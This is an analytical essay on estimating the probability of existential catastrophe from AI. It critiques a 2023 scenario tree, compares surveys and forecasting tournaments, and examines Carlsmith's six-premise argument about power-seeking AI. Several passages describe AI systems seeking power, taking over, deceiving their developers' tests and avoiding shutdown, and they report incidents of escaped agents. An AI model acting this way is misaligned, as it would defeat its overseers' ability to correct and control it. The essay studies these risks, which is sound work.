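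The label matters because the entrants state their main finding in the same terms, writing that the probability of existential catastrophe given loss of control is about equal to the probability given no loss of control. The joint probabilities are close, at 5.7% and 6.0%, but the conditional ones are 63% and 36%, so a loss-of-control catastrophe is nearly twice as likely to be permanent. Their argument for funding work on both categories still holds, since it depends on how much each contributes to the total. But a government official who read the 5.7% as labelled would wrongly conclude from the model that humanity nearly always recovers after losing control of AGI.

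The 63% applies only to loss of control that has already killed at least 10% of the world's population, because the tree contains only catastrophes. It excludes incidents like OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026. The probability of existential catastrophe given any loss of control, including cases that people contain, must therefore be lower than 63%, but we can't work out how much lower from the model.

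### Categories that do not match

The starting figure and the branches cover different sets of futures. The 26% counts only catastrophes that kill a large part of humanity, but some outcomes in the branches need not kill anyone. The first category includes a bloodless AI takeover. The second includes stable totalitarianism and what the entrants call a "lame" future, in which humanity locks in poor values or institutions. Because the 26% excludes existential catastrophes of this kind, the 11.7% derived from it is probably too low on this count.

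The 46% has a further mismatch. *Ragnarök* forecasters were asked about AI failures, while other questions in the series covered nuclear war and biological risks. *Probability of AI caused disaster* quotes the definition of an AI failure as a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". If a terrorist designs a virus with the help of an AI system, a forecaster could reasonably count the result under either AI or biotechnology. The entrants count it under AI. Their second category includes such cases, and they gave it 65% of the starting figure.

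If the forecasters mostly counted such cases elsewhere, the starting figure would consist largely of loss of control. In the extreme case where it consists entirely of loss of control, the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control would be 26% × 63% = 16%, almost three times the published figure, and misuse would need a separate, additional estimate. The truth probably lies between these two readings, but this is one of the largest uncertainties in the model, and the entrants don't discuss it.

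The entrants count mixed cases as loss of control, such as a nuclear war that results from confusion after a power-seeking AI system corrupts public debate. This rule gives loss of control the largest possible share, so it works against their argument that the other category deserves more attention. If a fifth of the 5.7% came from mixed cases and was moved to the other category, the loss-of-control share of existential catastrophes would fall from 49% to 39%.

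The treatment of gradual scenarios has the opposite effect, lowering the loss-of-control share. The entrants describe "value erosion" as competitive pressure overwhelming humanity's ability to steer the future, which is very close to gradual disempowerment. Yet they place it under malicious intent and misuse, where it doesn't fit, while counting the similar production web as loss of control. If value erosion accounted for 1 of the 6.0 points in the second category, moving it would raise the loss-of-control share to 57%.

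### Changing the inputs

The Metaculus forecasts have dropped since 2023. The probability of a 10% fall in population went from 38% to 35% by 2025, and the probability that AI would be responsible went from 46% to 25% by June 2026. These values give a starting figure of 35% × 25% ÷ 65% = 13.5%, about half the original, so every probability in the final table also drops by about half. The shares stay the same because the starting figure multiplies both categories equally.

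Changing recoverability affects the shares less than one might expect. The entrants claim that their conclusion would hold even if more than 95% of loss-of-control catastrophes were unrecoverable. Their table supports this, since even at 100%, loss of control could contribute at most 9.1 percentage points, against 6.0 for everything else. The fraction of catastrophes that involve loss of control matters more. The table below shows the effect of changing one part of the model at a time.

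| Change to the model | Existential, loss of control | Existential, other | Total | Loss-of-control share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (published result) | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Newer Metaculus forecasts | 3.0% | 3.1% | 6.1% | 49% |
| 95% of loss-of-control catastrophes are unrecoverable | 8.6% | 6.0% | 14.6% | 59% |
| 20% of other catastrophes are unrecoverable | 5.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% | 63% |
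| Half of all catastrophes involve loss of control | 8.1% | 4.6% | 12.8% | 64% |

None of these changes makes either category negligible, so the finding that both matter is more robust than the 6% itself, at least if one accepts the 26% as a total for both. The 6% depends directly on the starting figure, and forecasters disagreed widely about that figure. *Probability of AI caused disaster* reports lower and upper quartiles of 14% and 52% for the first Metaculus question and 15% and 75% for the second. Combining the two low values gives a starting figure of 3%, and combining the two high values gives 60%. The probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control would then range from 0.7% to 13%. This exaggerates the spread somewhat, since a forecaster who was low on one question need not have been low on the other.

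The entrants used a single number for each input and warned that this ruled out an analysis of uncertainty. One of the winning essays, by Alex Bates, was about this problem. Single numbers can also bias the result if the inputs tend to be high or low together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two views get equal weight. The optimistic view gives catastrophe a probability of 10% and a 30% chance of being unrecoverable if it happens. The pessimistic view puts these figures at 42% and 60%. The averages are 26% and 45%, the same as in the model, and multiplying them gives 11.7%. But multiplying within each view first gives 3% and 25.2%, which average 14.1%. The model's method would therefore understate the risk by 2.4 percentage points.

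The entrants found their total close to a Metaculus figure, but they compared a probability that assumes AGI by 2070 with one that does not. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a third question, on whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. In May 2023 forecasters put this at 68%, and 17% × 68% gives about 12%, close to the model's 11.7%. Dividing the 12% by 65%, as the entrants did with their own figure, gives 18%, so their estimate was about a third lower than the forecasters'. By 2025 the third forecast had dropped to 30%. With all three newer values, the Metaculus figure is 4.0%, below the 6.1% that the model would now produce.

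### The advice to funders and the replies

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* ends by advising Open Philanthropy to look beyond misaligned, power-seeking AI, which the entrants took to be its main concern. They suggested research on preventing nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or more severe. For nuclear war, they suggested, for example, giving leaders more time to decide and moving away from launch-on-warning, the policy of firing before incoming missiles land. For pandemics, they proposed stricter rules on using AI in research that could also produce weapons, and stronger international agreements on biological weapons. They thought Open Philanthropy was well placed to help because it already funded work on both AI and biosecurity.

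Roughly equal shares are a reason to look at both categories, but to judge where a grant would prevent more harm, a funder also needs to know how much of each risk the money would remove. Some of the nuclear risk would exist without AI. The entrants cite a 2019 estimate of a 0.38% chance per year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, with an 11% chance that severe nuclear winter follows. Multiplying these and compounding from 2023 to 2100 gives about a 3% chance of severe nuclear winter from such an exchange, without any effect from AI. The entrants expect AGI to raise this chance considerably, but only the increase is a risk from AI.

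A commenter, David, objected that Open Philanthropy already funded much work on AI and biosecurity. He also doubted that a pandemic made with AI would need different defences, as long as people remained in control of the AI. Early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and fast vaccine production would all still help, and he did not see how an AI system without superhuman ability could do the scariest things people had described. If he is right, 36% is too high an estimate for the share of other catastrophes that are unrecoverable, and the result moves towards the fourth row of the table above.

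One entrant answered that a search of the grants database had found nothing on AI and biosecurity, and that AI might produce highly novel strains. David said the relevant work fell under broader grants on biological risk. He had also pointed out that the model ignored cyberattacks, and the entrant conceded that the team had not thought about them. The entrant added that the team should have spoken to at least a few researchers instead of relying so heavily on published work. David agreed, but noted that getting estimates from experts is harder than reviewing the literature.

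## What surveys and forecasters say about each branch

The 2023 scenario tree relied on its entrants' guesses about how often a catastrophe would involve loss of control. Surveys and forecasting projects draw on far more people, but most of them ask about AI as a whole. Two projects, a 2020 survey of safety researchers and a small 2023 study of forecasters, asked about loss of control alongside other causes in a way that allows a comparison.

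### A survey that asked for shares

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) addressed this question most directly in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

Three of the five scenarios involve loss of control. In "Superintelligence", named after a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence during training and fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the mildest, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future.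 The other two scenarios are a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse.

The median respondent gave the three loss-of-control scenarios 50% in total, close to the 49% share of existential catastrophes in the 2023 tree. Some of this agreement is probably coincidence. The survey's threshold was lower, for example, because losing "some influence" was enough to count.

The median estimates for single scenarios were close together, at 10% to 12.5% each and 20% for "other", but individual researchers disagreed a lot. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents also weren't confident in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

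Nobody knows how much of the "other" option is loss of control. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that it is more honest in such cases to report both a lower and an upper bound. For example, if one face of a die certainly has a star and three more might have one, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. In the survey, the mean answers were 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other". The average loss-of-control share is therefore about half if none of "other" is loss of control, and about three-quarters if all of it is.

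Clarke and colleagues warned that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive and called the results "signposts". The respondents had also chosen to work on AI risk, and they answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed a much broader population of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Another version named the cause as human inability to control future advanced AI systems.

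The median answer was 5% to the general question about AI catastrophe and 10% to the question about catastrophe from loss of control. These medians contradict each other, because every catastrophe in the second question also counts in the first. The respondents may each have been consistent, since AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Dividing the second median by the first would make loss of control 200% of the total risk, so the two medians can't be used to estimate its share.

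AI Impacts summarises the results as a 5–10% chance of extinction across differently worded questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises newspaper headlines that shortened this further, to a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity". The question behind that figure also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

Respondents to the surveys also divided 100% probability among five grades for the long-run effect of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022, the median for the worst grade was 5%. The grades cover every possible future without overlap, but they sort futures by how good they are, so a misuse catastrophe and an AI takeover end up in the same grade.

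Publication dates can also make survey opinions look more recent than they are. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results of the 2024 round came out only in September 2026, so even the newest round records opinions from well before that summer's break-ins by AI agents.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens up to 2100, and could earn money by persuading others. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

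| Median forecast by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe due to AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction due to AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts in the AI rows are AI specialists only, while those in the other rows come from every field in the tournament. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds.

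The table gives some idea of how AI compares with other threats to humanity, but it treats AI as a single cause, so a rogue system and a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could both count. Even the share of AI as a whole is uncertain. The superforecasters' medians for extinction were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, which add up to 0.46%, less than half of their 1% for extinction from any cause.

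People who were pessimistic about AI also tended to be pessimistic about pathogens and nuclear weapons. Forecasters may therefore disagree partly because they differ in how dangerous they think the world is in general. That would raise or lower all of a forecaster's estimates together and affect the shares much less.

The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts dropped out at a higher rate (51% versus 19%). Estimates can also depend heavily on the format of the question. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who are more used to thinking about probabilities.

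The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-range questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts did, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but a Google DeepMind system reached a gold-medal score in 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' timing, but it is much weaker evidence about whether highly capable systems would escape control.

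### Two camps and eight weeks of argument

The institute followed this up with an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

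The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they now thought such a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe that would count.

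At a participant's suggestion, the team also asked about separate routes to extinction by 2100. The median answers are the closest thing in the forecasting literature to a comparison between branches.

| Route to extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

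If the first two rows count as loss of control, it makes up about 97% of the concerned group's extinction risk (15 ÷ 15.5) but only 50% of the sceptics' (0.03 ÷ 0.06). Unintentional extinction might belong elsewhere, such as under DeepMind's "mistakes", and excluding it lowers the shares to 77% and 33%. The two groups seem to disagree about the proportions as well as the total. A sceptic who wants to prevent extinction has as much reason to look at misuse as at rogue AI, whereas misuse makes up very little of the risk the concerned group expects.

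Both groups learned to summarise the other side's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. They also agreed on more than one would expect from the headline numbers. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the groups also gave similar probabilities, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being.

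The two groups differed widely on timing, though. The concerned group put 35% on one of these outcomes happening before 2100. The sceptics put 7.6% on it and placed most of their probability after 2200. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This would be close to loss of control over civilisation, but some participants did not think it would necessarily be bad.

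The sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant field and how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Several sceptics stressed robotics, since an AI system needs some way to act in the physical world. The sceptical group gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

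The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring their views closer together. The best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Sceptics put the chance of this at 1% and would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The concerned group put the chance at 25% and would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it didn't happen. A typical pair from opposing groups started 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer would narrow that gap by only 1.2 points on average. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to this question but doesn't settle it, because Hugging Face stopped the agents.

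Other evidence might drive the camps further apart. If several well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group would be much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts.

### Statements from the laboratories in 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary has "this decade" instead, which would leave about four years rather than ten. Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction, so it excludes a takeover that people survive but could include a pandemic that people deliberately start with AI's help.

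Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic the same week, warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He spoke of companies racing to build systems they cannot fully control, so he clearly had loss of control in mind, but he gave no probability. A year earlier, in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% without saying which outcomes he meant. His figure may include mass unemployment or a dictatorship, so nobody can work out how much of it is loss of control.

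### What each number measures

| Source | Respondents | What the number measures | Number | Loss-of-control share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | 75 safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Three loss-of-control scenarios, given an existential catastrophe due to AI | 50% | 50%, asked directly |
| Grace and colleagues, general question | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment due to AI | 5% | None |
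| Grace and colleagues, control question | AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome due to inability to control AI | 10% | None; larger than the total |
| Persuasion tournament | AI experts; superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | 3%; 0.38% | None |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, main question | 11 concerned; 11 sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse due to AI by 2100 | 20%; 0.12% | None |
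| Rosenberg and colleagues, routes to extinction | The same people | Extinction that AI causes, intentionally or not | 15%; 0.03% (sums of medians) | About 97%; 50% |
| Hubinger | One researcher, 2026 | Extinction due to AI within a decade | Over 10% | None |
| Amodei | One executive, 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% | None |

Calculating a share requires two estimates that cover the same outcome and deadline and come from the same respondents. Most of these estimates can't be paired this way. For example, dividing the sceptics' 0.03% by the tournament's 0.38% would mix different respondents and different definitions of what AI "causes".

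Even when everyone answers the same questions, the medians for each branch may not add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters put loss of control at 1%, 2% and 30%, and misuse at 30%, 2% and 1%, respectively. Both medians are 2%, for a sum of 4%, but the forecasters' own totals are 31%, 4% and 31%, with a median of 31%. The 97% and 50% in the table come from adding and dividing medians, so they are rough.

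Clarke and colleagues avoided this by asking each person for a complete split. Their 50% is still hard to combine with a probability from another study, because it weights every respondent equally, however likely they think a catastrophe is. As with the averages in the 2023 tree, multiplying the two would give too low a result if people who expect a catastrophe also tend to attribute it to loss of control. To avoid this error, researchers have to ask the same people for both the total probability of catastrophe and the split.

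## The steps that lead to loss of control

Most of these surveys asked for the overall probability of a catastrophe. Another method is to list the events that would have to happen first and estimate their probabilities one at a time. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for one part of the loss-of-control branch, a takeover by misaligned AI systems that seek power. His chain of six premises is the single-route model that the 2023 scenario tree was meant to broaden.

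### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith considers what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) AI systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. The deadline for every premise is 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

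| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
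| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The right-hand column gives the probability of getting at least as far as each step. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 13.5% chance of more than $1 trillion of damage and a 5.4% chance of a permanent takeover. The $1 trillion threshold is about 700 times the level of damage at which Apollo Research stops calling a failure only a "deviation".

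He rounds the final product to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He leaves out misuse and forms of misalignment that don't involve seeking power.

Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. He expects perfect alignment to be very difficult, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and developers can limit what it can do and where it is used. Testing should reveal many problems, and the threat of lawsuits or regulation would make a questionable system less attractive to release.

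On the fourth premise, he expects smaller accidents to give people some warning. Companies and governments would also have strong reasons to avoid a failure that costs as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. But he is pessimistic about international cooperation and thinks the least careful developers would put pressure on everyone else.

### The revised estimate and the reviews

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, so it isn't clear which premises he changed. To reach 10% by changing the fifth premise alone, he would have had to raise it from 40% to 78%. For his original estimate, low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

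Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report. Twelve reviewers' estimates are public, with a median of about 3% and a range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Those two answers alone lower the product by a factor of 32,000 compared with Carlsmith's.

One of Thorstad's objections is to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find power useful. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to the mathematical results others have offered in support of this idea.

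The highest estimate comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he expects AI to go almost directly from doing little harm to being able to kill everyone, so he thinks few accidents would cause damage in the trillion-dollar range. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this view and said he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise.

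Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the six premises probabilities of 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. These multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Catastrophes in which one of the premises is false could explain part of the gap, but he also had doubts about the method, as do several other critics.

### Where an intervention can act

Interventions could target each premise in Carlsmith's report, though the report does not assess them. Limits on training very large models would lower the probability of the first premise, and using specialised tools instead of general agents would lower that of the second. Alignment research would make the third less likely, stricter rules on deployment the fourth, and better ways of shutting down rogue systems the fifth. The sixth is mostly a judgement about values.

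Because the result is a product, halving any one factor halves the total, from 5.1% to 2.6%, as long as the others stay the same. Some factors are harder to halve than others. Halving the probability of the third premise requires raising the chance of avoiding the problem from 60% to 80%, while halving that of the second requires raising it from 20% to 60%. The same absolute reduction removes more of the total risk at a less likely step, so a cut of 10 percentage points removes a quarter of the total at the third premise but only an eighth at the second.

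### Why the other factors may not stay fixed

Carlsmith's own numbers show how one premise can affect another. In a shorter version of the argument, he dropped the premise about incentives and lowered the one about alignment from 40% to 35%. His reason was that without strong incentives, a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. The 35% is an average over futures with strong incentives (80%) and weak ones (20%), so the figure for weak incentives, x, follows from

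80% × 40% + 20% × x = 35%,

which gives x = 15%.

If a policy halves the probability of strong incentives, from 80% to 40%, the average probability of the alignment premise falls from 35% to 25% (40% × 40% + 60% × 15%). This reduces the risk by 29% if the later steps are equally likely in both kinds of future. The six-premise chain would give a 50% reduction, because it omits catastrophes that happen where incentives are weak.

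A measure can also leave the remaining cases more dangerous on average. Soares expects that developers who find a system plotting against people would retrain it until the plotting no longer shows up in their tests, without removing the cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the third premise covers clumsy and deceptive systems in equal shares. Clumsy systems have a 6% chance of taking over and deceptive ones a 46% chance, for an average of 26%, which matches Carlsmith's 65% × 40%. A test that catches only the clumsy systems halves the probability of the third premise. But the chance of takeover in the remaining cases rises from 26% to 46%, so the total risk falls by only about 12%.

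Preventing small accidents might have a similar side effect if people would have learned from them. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how much people would learn. Soares points to the weak reforms after the coronavirus pandemic, which he regards as a $10 trillion warning about biological risks. Carlsmith answers that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, provoked a strong reaction. If Carlsmith is right, a measure that stops only small accidents could make the fourth and fifth premises more likely to be true, whereas little learning would be lost if Soares is right.

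Some side effects fall outside the chain. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak points out that restricting advanced models to governments and trusted parties may help with some scenarios but increase the danger that a few people gain too much power. Carlsmith's product would include the benefit but not the added danger.

### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, argues that breaking an event into many steps tends to make it look too unlikely, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His first complaint, quoted by Jeff Kaufman in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people multiply the probabilities they would give each step today. He says that for each later step, they should imagine that all the earlier steps have happened and ask what they would then believe.

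Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each of the last two, or 25% for both. When Trump had passed the first four, his chance on prediction markets was 75%, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*. Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. But Silver probably erred in assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have at most a 50% chance of passing the next.

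This complaint doesn't apply to every chain. Yudkowsky also criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. In a reply appended to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Kaufman said that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith intends his to be conditional too, though he admits that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe after several premises had come true.

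Even when people condition correctly, their estimates can still be biased downward because they are often reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%. A commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* noted that one could always add conditions that are almost certain to hold. If people give each of these only 99% out of modesty, ten of them lower the result by about 10%.

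Soares makes the same point about less certain steps. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so n steps give a result near 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. Soares's own answers also varied with the format. He got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he thought both were too low.

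Carlsmith replied that some events do need many things to happen. His example was someone who wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Treating this as one event would hide how unlikely it is. He thought people should work out how many separate conditions an argument really has, and if a common cause links several of them, make that cause its own premise. He also thought that an argument about AI takeover needs at least three conditions: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

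His three-premise version gives 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6%, slightly less than the original. If the number of steps had been the main influence on his answer, the shorter version should have given a much higher figure. This is weak evidence, though, because, as he acknowledges, he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of six premises.

### The claim that ruin has many routes

Soares's deeper objection is that Carlsmith may have broken down the wrong outcome. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, a forum post under his username, So8res (2022), he argues that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. In his view, at least one leading developer needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers need to solve the technical problem, largely before they have a dangerous system to study. The organisation that builds the system also has to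 recognise a real solution and keep the technology from leaking. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

In his review he illustrated the effect with numbers he said were not his own. If survival needs enough time (50%), an easy enough technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), its probability is 22.5%. Carlsmith found this framing helpful but doubted that survival strictly needs all three. For instance, a mediocre research community might still solve an easy version of the problem.

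Soares acknowledges that the chance of survival is higher than the product of the chances of each step needed for it, because a society that handles one step well is more likely to handle the others. He remains pessimistic because he thinks society is generally incompetent and most of the steps would therefore fail together.

Adding up many separate routes to disaster can also exaggerate the risk. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this as the reverse of Yudkowsky's complaint. Suppose ten routes that can't happen together each have a true probability of 1%. An analyst who gives each one 3% is off by only two percentage points on any single route but puts the total at 30% instead of 10%.

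### A test with correlated steps

Suppose three steps each have a 50% chance of going badly, and the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. In a careless world each step goes badly 90% of the time, and in a careful world 10%, so the average for each step is still 50%.

If ruin requires all three steps to go badly, multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. The correct probability is

50% × 0.9³ + 50% × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

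If survival requires all three steps to go well, multiplying gives a 12.5% chance of survival, when the correct figure is again 36.5%.

| What the outcome requires | Probability of ruin, ignoring the link | Correct probability of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Ruin requires all three steps to go badly | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Survival requires all three steps to go well | 87.5% | 63.5% |

Ignoring the common cause therefore leads optimists to underestimate the risk and pessimists to overestimate it. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can still give the right answer if the analyst updates each one on the outcomes of the earlier steps. Once the first step has gone badly, the world is probably careless, so the second has an 82% chance of going badly. If the second does too, the chance for the third rises to 89%. The product, 50% × 82% × 89%, is 36.5%.

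Correcting for the link reduces the gap between the two rows from 75 percentage points to 27. The remaining gap reflects a disagreement about whether a single failure is enough for disaster. In a comment on Soares's post, the forum user titotal objected that it assumes an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity, but doesn't list this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. He cited the board game Go, where only about a year separated the first AI victory over a professional from the last human victory over the best AI. It is uncertain how far success at a board game carries over to seizing power in the physical world, and the argument about many routes depends heavily on the answer.

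The common cause also affects estimates of how much an intervention reduces risk. Suppose better institutions lower the probability of a careless world from 50% to 25%. Each step then has a 30% chance of going badly. For the first row of the table, simply multiplying the step probabilities gives a fall in risk from 12.5% to 2.7%, a relative reduction of 78%. Correctly accounting for the common cause gives a fall from 36.5% to 18.3%, a relative reduction of only 50% but almost twice as many percentage points.

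### Superforecasters' answers to the same premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises. He reports their final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product, Carlsmith | Running product, superforecasters |
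|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible systems | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Difficult alignment | 40% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the rest. They nearly agreed with him about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Most of the disagreement is about what happens afterwards, since they gave such a disaster a 5% chance of leading to permanent disempowerment and he gave it 40%. Carlsmith considers the sixth premise largely a question of ethics, so a good forecasting record is of limited help in judging it. If his 95% for that premise replaced their 40%, the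 product of their estimates would still be only 0.5%.

When the superforecasters estimated the whole argument directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate steps. This gap is what we would expect if Yudkowsky's objection were right, but it doesn't prove the objection, because multiplying a group's medians can mislead in the same way as adding them. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. This estimate can't be compared directly with the 1%, because it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe.

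Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions. But he said their lower numbers had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

### From a chain to a network

Analysts can divide the route to takeover into steps differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, treats misalignment and power-seeking as separate steps, while Carlsmith combines them. Separating them helps in judging a training method that leaves an AI system with the wrong goals but stops it from seeking power.

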